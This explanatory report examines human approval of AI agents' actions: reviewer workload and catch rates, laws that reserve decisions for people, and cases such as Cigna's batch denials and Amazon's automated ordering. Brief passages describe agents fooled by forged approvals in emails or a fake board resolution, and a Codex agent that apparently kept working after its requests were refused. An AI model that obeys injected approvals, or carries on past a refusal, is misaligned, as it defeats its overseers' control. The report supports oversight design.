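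An approval is only useful if it came from the approver. OpenAI tells developers to treat only the user's own instructions as permission, and never an email, web page or document, even if its text claims to override the policy. If a supplier writes, "Finance has already approved our new bank account," the agent should check this claim. Journalists fooled Anthropic's AI shopkeepers with a false board resolution. Such forgery is harder if the firm records approvals in a system that agents can read but can't write to.

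Approvers need to be able to do more than approve or reject individual actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting them stop an agent, pause the whole workflow, withdraw access to a tool and reverse pending actions. A reviewer who sees five wrong refunds in ten minutes can then halt refunds instead of rejecting them one by one.

### What the approver sees

Some products show the approver almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found prompts that amounted to "Allow this action?", with no context. Other products show the raw command, which a programmer may understand but an accountant probably won't. The most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file, mostly accompany file edits and plans. Approvals of single commands are much more common and usually show less information.

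OpenAI wants each request to explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data or make the change. If the data are sensitive, the request should also say who will receive them and why.

At the wholesaler, a poor request would be "Pay invoice 4471, £7,200". A better one would add that the supplier changed its bank account yesterday, that its invoices are usually about £1,800, and that the bank can't recall the payment once it's sent. The software should take these facts from the firm's own records, because an agent that has misunderstood an invoice will probably also describe it wrongly.

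More detail in an approval request eventually stops helping. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes read little or none of the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. When answering a permission request, 31.8% checked the file it named and 25.2% focused on the command or title. So a changed bank account should appear in the first line of a request, with the rest available to anyone who wants it. The researchers also suggest stating whether the action can be undone, and how.

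Approvers may need to be told what to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence of the particular fault. For the changed bank account, "Ring the supplier on the number in last year's contract" would be a more useful instruction than "Please review carefully".

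The options given to the approver also matter. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver edit a proposed action as well as accept or reject it. If an agent proposes ordering 400 boxes of paper and the buyer wants 250, the buyer can change the quantity and send the order instead of rejecting it and hoping for a better proposal.

A rejection can be ambiguous. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A buyer who rejects a £900 courier may mean that the agent should find a cheaper one, or that the customer can wait. The researchers recommend letting people refuse a single action separately from ruling out the whole approach.

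### How many reviewers the firm needs

The wholesaler's agents take 1,000 actions an hour. If its rules hold 10% of them for human approval, reviewers receive 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, those requests take 200 minutes to review, which would require 3.3 people working without breaks.

Holding 10% of actions for human approval is within the range of current practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If a person intervened at least every ten steps, 50 agents each taking 20 steps an hour would need at least 100 interventions an hour.

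*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, expresses the limit as a short condition. Let V be the number of items to review in a period, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total time at that depth. Proper review of everything is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

With three reviewers, C is 180 minutes an hour and V × L is 200, so the queue grows by ten requests an hour. After eight hours, 80 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about 53 minutes. Four reviewers could keep up if nobody took a break, and the average wait would be about two minutes if requests arrived at random. If each person reviews for 45 minutes in every hour, the firm needs five.

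A firm may not notice that it has too few reviewers, because they can always clear the queue by reading less. Reviewers miss V × p × (1 − q) errors an hour, where V is the number of requests an hour, p is the share of requests that are wrong, and q is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 2% of the 100 requests an hour are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they catch one an hour and miss one. If rushing cuts their catch rate to 15%, they catch 0.3 an hour and miss 1.7. A manager who counts only the errors that reviewers report would wrongly conclude that the agents had improved.

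*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes what happens when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them. The firm still requires approval, but approvers increasingly rely on substitutes for understanding. For example, a reviewer might approve whatever has passed an automated test.

The firm can reduce V by changing what people approve. The table assumes two minutes for an action and five for a plan.

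| What people review | Requests an hour | Reviewers needed, without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 33.3 |
| The 10% of actions that the rules hold | 100 | 3.3 |
| Plans that each cover four held actions | 25 | 2.1 |
| Plans that each cover two held actions | 50 | 4.2 |
| Held actions that an automated reviewer considers doubtful (20%) | 20 | 0.7 |

Approving a plan that takes five minutes to read saves time only if it replaces more than two and a half separate approvals. If each plan contained two held actions, the firm would need more reviewers than it did when approving actions separately. Departures from the plan also add work. If the 25 plans led to ten extra requests an hour, the firm would need 2.4 reviewers.

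The automated reviewer saves the most labour, but some errors never reach a person. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong actions as doubtful and a person stops half of those. Together they stop 40% of wrong actions, compared with 50% for people who give all 100 requests their full attention. That is still much better than the 15% that tired reviewers stop.

The firm could also let the automated reviewer block all 20 doubtful actions each hour. This would stop 80% of the wrong actions, but about 18 of the 20 blocked would be right. A person who spends 40 minutes an hour checking them is useful mainly for letting the right ones go ahead. That may be worth the person's wages if customers are waiting for the goods.

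Academic results on this kind of screening are promising. Wang and colleagues describe RTBAS, a system that interrupts the user only for risky actions. Its developers reported that it prevented every targeted attack in their tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted such screening by April 2026. That finding is now partly out of date because Claude Code's auto mode has come into wide use.

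Another way to reduce requests is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes can't affect anything outside. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. An equal cut at the wholesaler would leave 16 requests an hour. Business agents would probably save less, because a purchase order has no effect until it leaves the sandbox. The agent could still draft orders there and submit them together for approval.

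Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 cases an hour and two minutes per review, the first system would need 13.1 reviewers and the second 9.9. The second may have needed less review because it was better at marking the cases it was likely to get wrong. A firm choosing between systems should therefore compare how much review each one needs, as well as their accuracy.

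### When nobody replies

A request needs a time limit, which the firm can set by working out when a delay would cause harm. The wholesaler's stock of paper, for example, will run out in nine days. If the supplier takes three days to deliver, somebody has to approve the order within six. The firm could give the buyer two days and then pass the request to her deputy for another two, which leaves two days to spare.

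If nobody answers a request in time, the default depends on whether wrongly approving it or wrongly blocking it would be worse. A request to pay a new supplier should lapse, since the supplier can wait and money paid to a fraudster won't come back. An order for essential stock might go ahead at last month's quantity. For most requests in between, passing them to someone else is safer than letting them lapse or go ahead, provided that person doesn't already have a full queue to review.

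OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses and acts on a user's behalf, has more than one default for when the user doesn't respond. On certain sites, a "watch mode" requires the user to supervise, according to OpenAI's help pages. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive. But when the agent asks for feedback and gets none, it can sometimes continue on its own, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

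Watch mode puts a human on the loop, and its default is safer than the one in the wholesaler's four o'clock message. But the software can only detect that the user is active, and someone can move a mouse without reading the screen.

Approvals should also expire. If the buyer approves 400 boxes at £18 on Monday and the agent can't place the order until Thursday, when the price is £24, it should ask again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authority again after delays, failed attempts or changes in circumstances.

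### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers' own accounts are a poor guide to how well they check. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third admitted they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this last figure is probably too low, and Anthropic's experiment gives some support for that view.

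The approval record should also show how long the approver spent on each request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this among the measures to track, along with the age of the queue, approvals per hour, and the rates of override and escalation. An approver who spends four seconds on a request that needs two minutes probably isn't checking it. But a request that stays open for two minutes may not have been checked either, since the approver could have been away from the screen.

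An organisation can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting some, but the software must block a planted action even if someone approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

The more errors a firm plants, the more precisely it can estimate how many its team catches. If the team catches 10 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If it catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A team that reviews 100 requests an hour for 160 hours a month handles 16,000 requests, so 100 planted errors would be one in 160. Reviewing them would take 200 minutes a month, less than an hour a week.

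The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the agents make. If every one is a payment of £1 million to an unknown company, reviewers will soon learn to recognise the test. Some should be errors that reviewers can find only by opening a record, for example when an invoice matches the order but not the delivery note. Past cases can also be used to test reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. If reviewers find the error when they have ten minutes but miss it in two, the firm has too many requests or too few people. If they miss it either way, they may lack information or training.

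The same report recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct what the agents did in a completed piece of work, what evidence they acted on, and where someone could have stepped in. This tests whether the reviewers understand the process well enough to intervene. The report also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, to maintain their skills and produce new examples for training the system.

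Once the firm has measured its catch rate, it can use that figure in the cost rule for approvals to check whether its thresholds still make sense. The firm may also find a cheaper fix than hiring in the results. If a team catches 60 of 100 planted errors in the first hour of a shift and 20 of 100 in the last, the wholesaler can try shorter review sessions before it looks for a sixth reviewer.

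## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

A firm can decide for itself whether a person approves its orders for printer paper, but it has less freedom over decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan, keeps her job or has an operation paid for. Laws in Europe and several American states reserve some of these decisions for people, or at least give the individual a right to have a person look at the decision again afterwards.

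### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without any human intervention.

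Software can still decide alone in three cases, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the individual has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. When a firm relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the individual obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

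Suppose the wholesaler's software refuses 30 days' credit to a self-employed decorator. He is an individual and may lose a job because of the refusal, so Article 22 could well apply. It wouldn't apply if the software refused the same credit to a building company, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The wholesaler might argue that the automated decision was necessary for its contract with the decorator. But Europe's data-protection authorities said in joint guidelines of 2018 that a decision isn't "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. If only ten decorators apply each week, a clerk could read the applications, so the automated decision probably wouldn't be necessary.

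Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so neither the article nor its right to contest applies if a person really makes the decision. A firm therefore has a reason to add a person who does very little.

### When a score is the decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other clients. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

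The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. Its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was its first interpretation of the article, according to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog. The judges set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the individual.

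The EU Court of Justice held that "decision" is a broad enough term to include a credit score, and SCHUFA's scores were plainly automated. In judging whether the scores affected people significantly, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. If a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

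The judges were worried about a gap in protection. A bank generally can't explain a score because it doesn't know how the agency reached it. If the agency's scoring didn't count as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score either.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which has to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts that it does.

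The CJEU also gave no figure for how closely a bank must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. A bank that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores will struggle to deny that the score is the decision, but it has a much better case if it refuses 600 after looking at their income and savings. The judges looked at what happened to applicants, not at how long anyone spent on a file, so having a clerk sign every refusal probably wouldn't change the result.

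SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply within one firm, where software recommends a decision and an employee approves it. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner noted that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that others then take.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says a draft compromise among the member states then appeared to drop the rewrite. The states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists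 no change to Article 22 among the GDPR changes it describes. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament had yet to start, so the existing article remained the law.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

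A British firm can now let software make most of its significant decisions about individuals, even if they don't fall under one of the three exceptions. The firm must tell the individual about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, according to the National Law Review.

The change probably matters most in areas like recruitment. If 3,000 people apply for 20 jobs, a British employer can have software reject most of them, provided the employer offers the safeguards and complies with other laws, such as discrimination law. An EU employer would also have to show that one of the exceptions applied, and convenience alone would not be enough.

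Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their reliability. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The UK's data-protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

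### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and the use of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

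None of this means that a person has to approve every decision. For some uses, a human on the loop may be enough.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. If each checker independently caught half of the false matches, the two together would catch 75%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same ones, for example because a photograph was blurred.

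These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law adopted in June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's article. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Only a clinician may deny

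American health insurers check whether a treatment is medically necessary, either before the patient has it or when the bill arrives. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets them use software for this, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

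The law usually lets software approve a claim but allows only a person to deny it. SB 1120's explicit ban on software lists only denial, delay and modification, although another sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for clinicians, which could be read to cover approvals too. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use, similarly require a health professional with relevant expertise to review a case before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary.

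Several states passed laws of their own in 2025, with different wording:

| State | Rule for health insurers |
|---|---|
| Texas | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement |

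An insurer in Nebraska might comply by having a doctor agree with the software. Arizona's rule is harder to satisfy that way, because the director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California has since applied a similar principle to treatment. Its AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

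The cost rule for approvals helps to explain the asymmetry. If an insurer wrongly pays for a $2,000 scan, it loses $2,000. If it wrongly refuses, it keeps the money and the patient bears the loss, which could be an undetected tumour. An insurer that counted only its own losses would have people check the payments and let software issue the denials, but the law reserves denials for people.

Requiring a doctor to review each denial also makes denials more expensive. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and a proper review takes five minutes, each denial costs the insurer $12.50, so it has no financial reason to contest a $10 blood test. Some unjustified claims will get through, and customers will pay for them through their premiums. That seems a reasonable price if the alternative is refusing treatment that people need.

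Under the rule, software still chooses which claims the doctor sees, and she may see each one with a suggestion that she deny it. The rule also covers only medical necessity, so software can still reject a claim because the policy excludes the treatment or a form lacks a code.

### Cigna's denials

In the best-known example of what these laws are meant to prevent, doctors signed the denials of insurance claims. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If a test or procedure wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign denials in batches.

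Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to do 50.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The 1.2-second average leaves no time to open most of the files, although a doctor could have studied a few claims and signed the rest in bulk.

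Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The timing matters for the patient's health, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Their complaint relies on ProPublica's figures, so it isn't independent evidence for the 1.2-second figure. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead, including an argument that the patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling wasn't a finding against Cigna.

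SB 1120 would cover a system like PXDX whether or not it counts as AI, because the law also applies to an "algorithm, or other software tool". But the ban on denials by software might not stop the practice, since a doctor signed each denial. The duty to consider the patient's history and circumstances is more useful, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds.

### Lemonade's automatic payments

Lemonade, an American company that insures homes, cars and pets, divides claims between software and employees in much the same way, although SB 1120 doesn't cover it. Its software can pay a simple claim within seconds, and employees handle the more complicated ones.

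Lemonade said in its 2020 share prospectus that its claims bot handled about a third of claims from start to finish, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". In May 2021, after critics asked how its AI judged the videos that customers submit with their claims, the company said that it never let AI reject a claim. Lemonade may have changed its practice in between, or "declining" may have meant only routine cases, such as a loss smaller than the customer's excess.

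In more recent statements to investors, Lemonade has put the automated share of claims at about 55%, which would leave about 45% for people. The figure doesn't show how many of those end in a denial, or how long an employee spends on each one. Cigna also had people sign its denials, so without that information we can't tell whether Lemonade's customers get a better review than Cigna's did.

Automatic payment suits the insurer even without a law. Paying a false claim for stolen headphones costs it $100 at most, and quick payment pleases the honest majority of customers. As with refunds, though, the insurer has to watch for customers who learn which stories the software accepts.

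### California's law on dismissal

The newest of these laws is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person has to corroborate the decision. She can use the data behind the system's output, or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

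Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner recorded 30% fewer items last month. A manager who checks the scanner's records will find the same figure, but her supervisor might know that the scanner was faulty for two weeks. The Act seems to allow either check, although only the supervisor's would save her job.

The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must name someone she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

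The Act doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so lawyers expect disputes about what it means. An employer in such a dispute has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. But the clause that puts this burden on employers mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, not dismissals. Earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed deactivation from other parts of it, so this looks like a drafting error that a court may have to resolve.

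The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check took a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it would cost $120, so the fine alone would justify the check only if the chance of paying it were above 24%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier version also let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final one leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

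Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor to SB 947 in October 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, evaluations and promotions, and protected contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Because SB 947 does not cover hiring, it leaves Californian employers free to let software reject job applicants, though the state's privacy regulations may restrict this.

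### What makes human involvement meaningful

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in British data-protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and an organisation may also owe it to a person who challenges a decision. In both roles, LOTI says this review should be timely, meaningful and competent. The European guidelines of 2018 similarly require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

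A Dutch case shows how a court may apply this. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review had been little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or that they had any real influence on the result.

These sources point to four requirements, which a regulator could test separately.

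| Requirement | What the reviewer needs | How a regulator could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power to change the result without asking permission or missing a target | Find decisions that reviewers changed and ask what happened to them afterwards |
| Information | The facts behind the recommendation, and whatever the individual has said | Compare the reviewer's screen with the complete file |
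| Time | Long enough to read the file | Compare the number of decisions per hour with the time a careful review takes |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and of the system's usual mistakes | Give reviewers past cases that contain known errors |

A reviewer needs all four. Cigna's doctors had medical training and the power to approve a claim, but they could hardly use either in the 1.2 seconds they spent on each case.

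Agreement rates, like approval rates, are weak evidence of how carefully people review. A better test is to change the recommendation and see whether the decision changes with it. The regulator could take 200 closed loan files, randomly mark half "refuse" and half "approve", and have the bank's staff decide them all again.

If staff refuse 90% of the files marked "refuse" and 10% of those marked "approve", the label has moved the refusal rate by 80 percentage points, and the software is in effect deciding. If the rates are 55% and 45%, a difference of only 10 points, the staff are mostly deciding for themselves. Staff who know about the test will probably take more care than usual, so a large difference would be strong evidence that they follow the label, while a small one would be weaker evidence that they don't.

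None of these laws sets a minimum reading time or a minimum catch rate. A minimum reading time would be easy to evade. It would be harder to evade a minimum catch rate, but someone would have to choose the figure and pay for the tests.

### A signature or a judgement?

Critics object that laws like these produce signatures rather than judgement. A legislature can require a person to take part but can't easily make her think, and the evidence suggests that approvers catch few errors. The firm also chooses the reviewer, sets her workload and pays her. If it wants to comply as cheaply as possible, it will give her a long queue of cases and a button to approve them. This may leave the people affected by the decisions worse off, because the firm can tell them that a person has considered their case.

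Defenders can reply that the right to contest a decision is often the more valuable protection. The person affected knows things the reviewer doesn't, such as that the scanner was broken or that the debt belonged to someone with the same name. She also has only one case to think about and a strong reason to get it right.

Few people use this right, however. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that patients appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if even 5% were wrong, appeals against fewer than 1% of denials could correct only a small part of them.

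The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision about them only if it was solely automated, so a firm that adds a human reviewer can claim that the right no longer applies. The individual would then have to show that the review was a sham, usually without access to the firm's records. California's SB 947 gives a dismissed employee a contact and a description of her data, but no right to have anyone reconsider the dismissal.

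A legislature could avoid this problem by basing the right on the decision's effect, whether or not a person took part. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this by letting people significantly affected by many high-risk systems ask for an explanation even if an employee made the final decision. American health insurance rules go further. Patients in most plans can appeal against a denial that a doctor signed and, if it depended on medical judgement, can then ask for an independent outside review. Neither step requires them to prove that the doctor spent too little time on the case.

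## How does a decision move from approval to full automation, and back?

Where the law allows it, firms usually hand over authority for a decision in stages. At first the system only recommends, then it acts once a person approves, and later it acts alone within limits. A firm can also go back a stage, although by then it may have fewer people who know how to do the work.

### What each stage can show

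| Stage | Who acts | What the firm should know before it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A person decides and can see the system's advice | The advice would have worked out at least as well as people's own decisions |
| Action with approval | The system acts after a person approves | Reviewers with a known catch rate have found few or no errors in many cases |
| Action within limits | The system acts alone below a set amount | Random samples of finished decisions are good, and the limits and the off switch work when staff test them |

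The first stage is a low-risk test because a bad recommendation does no harm unless somebody follows it. The wholesaler could run its ordering software for three months without sending any of the orders, then work out how much stock each warehouse would have had. Comparing the software's orders with the buyers' is a weaker test because the software could match the buyers by repeating their mistakes, such as ordering too much every December.

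Some decisions are hard to test this way. The wholesaler can use its paper sales to estimate what would have happened if it had ordered 400 boxes instead of 250, but it can't know how a supplier would have answered an offer that nobody made.

The move from the second stage to the third matters most because errors no longer have to get past a reviewer. Firms often make this move when the system "has been running fine for a while". The length of time needed can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

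### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose software has prepared n payments and every one was right. If each payment has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

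p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 cases without an error, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. After 300, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1%. A single error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the firm would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.1%.

But a "clean" case is only one in which nobody found an error. If reviewers catch a share q of errors, the limit becomes 3 / (q × n). If they catch half, the firm needs 6,000 clean cases to support an error rate below 0.1%. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would need about 22,000, and approval fatigue could raise that number as reviewers work through more cases.

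The cost rule for approvals compares the cost of a review with the average loss it prevents, p × q × L. After n reviews that find no errors, the rule of three puts p × q probably below 3 / n, whatever the catch rate. If each review costs $3, it stops being worth its cost once n is larger than L in dollars. So 6,000 clean reviews justify ending the clerk's review of payments on which an error would cost up to $6,000.

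A clerk's clean record doesn't show that the payments she approved are safe. If she catches half of the errors, errors could still cost $6 per payment, and if she catches 13.6%, they could cost about $22. A reviewer who misses more errors is more likely to have a clean record, which is a reason to measure the clerk's catch rate with planted errors before relying on hers.

Large decisions stay with people partly because they are rare. A firm that signs one warehouse lease a month would take 250 years to collect 3,000 cases.

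The assumption most likely to fail is that the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 30 orders a day for 100 days, and the most likely fault is a bad data feed that spoils a whole day's orders. The firm has then tested the feed only 100 times, so the most it can conclude is that fewer than 3% of days will go wrong. A record of 3,000 repeat orders for paper is also weak evidence of how a first order from a new supplier will go, so the firm should count those first orders separately.

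### What restarts the count

A clean record is evidence about only one system, doing one kind of work under one set of conditions. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one but make different ones, in places where nobody has learned to look. New instructions or tools can also introduce different mistakes. If the wholesaler lets its ordering agent book freight as well, the agent can make errors that could not have appeared in the old record.

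This testing can take up much of a system's working life. At 40 orders a day, the wholesaler needs 75 working days to reach 3,000 orders. If its vendor replaces the model every four months, or about 85 working days, the firm will finish testing each model only about 10 working days before the next arrives.

An organisation can save time by testing the new model on old cases whose results it already knows, provided the vendor hasn't used them to tune the model. This could take a night instead of four months. The test doesn't help when the market changes, because the old cases predate the change. If a shipping route closes and delivery times double, an order that was right in May may be wrong in June, even though the software is the same.

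People needn't approve everything again after a restart. The wholesaler could cut the limit for unreviewed orders from £10,000 to £1,000, since it takes fewer clean cases to justify risking a smaller loss. It could then raise the limit as the new record grows.

### Amazon takes its hands off the wheel

Amazon's retail division went through much the same stages in the 2010s. Its vendor managers decided how much of a brand's stock to buy and which warehouses to put it in, negotiated the price, and placed the orders. In 2012 the company's leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work.

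TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes how Amazon's scientists tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what staff had achieved. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. Once the predictions were good enough, the company added them to managers' ordering tools as advice. In 2015 it began letting the software act by itself in a programme called "Hands off the Wheel".

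Amazon moved demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to software, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. In about 2016, its managers also stopped negotiating "lightning deals", which are short sales of popular products. Brands instead entered their offers in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would take.

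At first a manager could easily override the software. If a brand told her about a coming advertising campaign, she could increase the order to meet demand that the software hadn't forecast. Later the approval process was in effect reversed, because she had to justify any change and get a category manager's approval for some. Senior leaders also set targets for the share of the software's decisions that staff should leave unchanged.

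Former employees told Bloomberg that Amazon discouraged overrides because the software had proved accurate. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager until 2016, agreed that it was "a better model". They may well be right, but neither account gives error rates. A fall in overrides wouldn't prove that the software had improved, because overrides also fall when managers tire of justifying themselves. The targets don't measure the quality of decisions either. They measure how much authority has moved, which a company can increase by order.

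Amazon also had a commercial reason to automate quickly. In 2015, outside merchants on its marketplace, who set their own prices, outsold its retail team. One person familiar with the finances put the marketplace's operating margin at 10%, against 5% for the retail business. Software was cheaper than managers, so it would still have been attractive if it performed only as well as they did.

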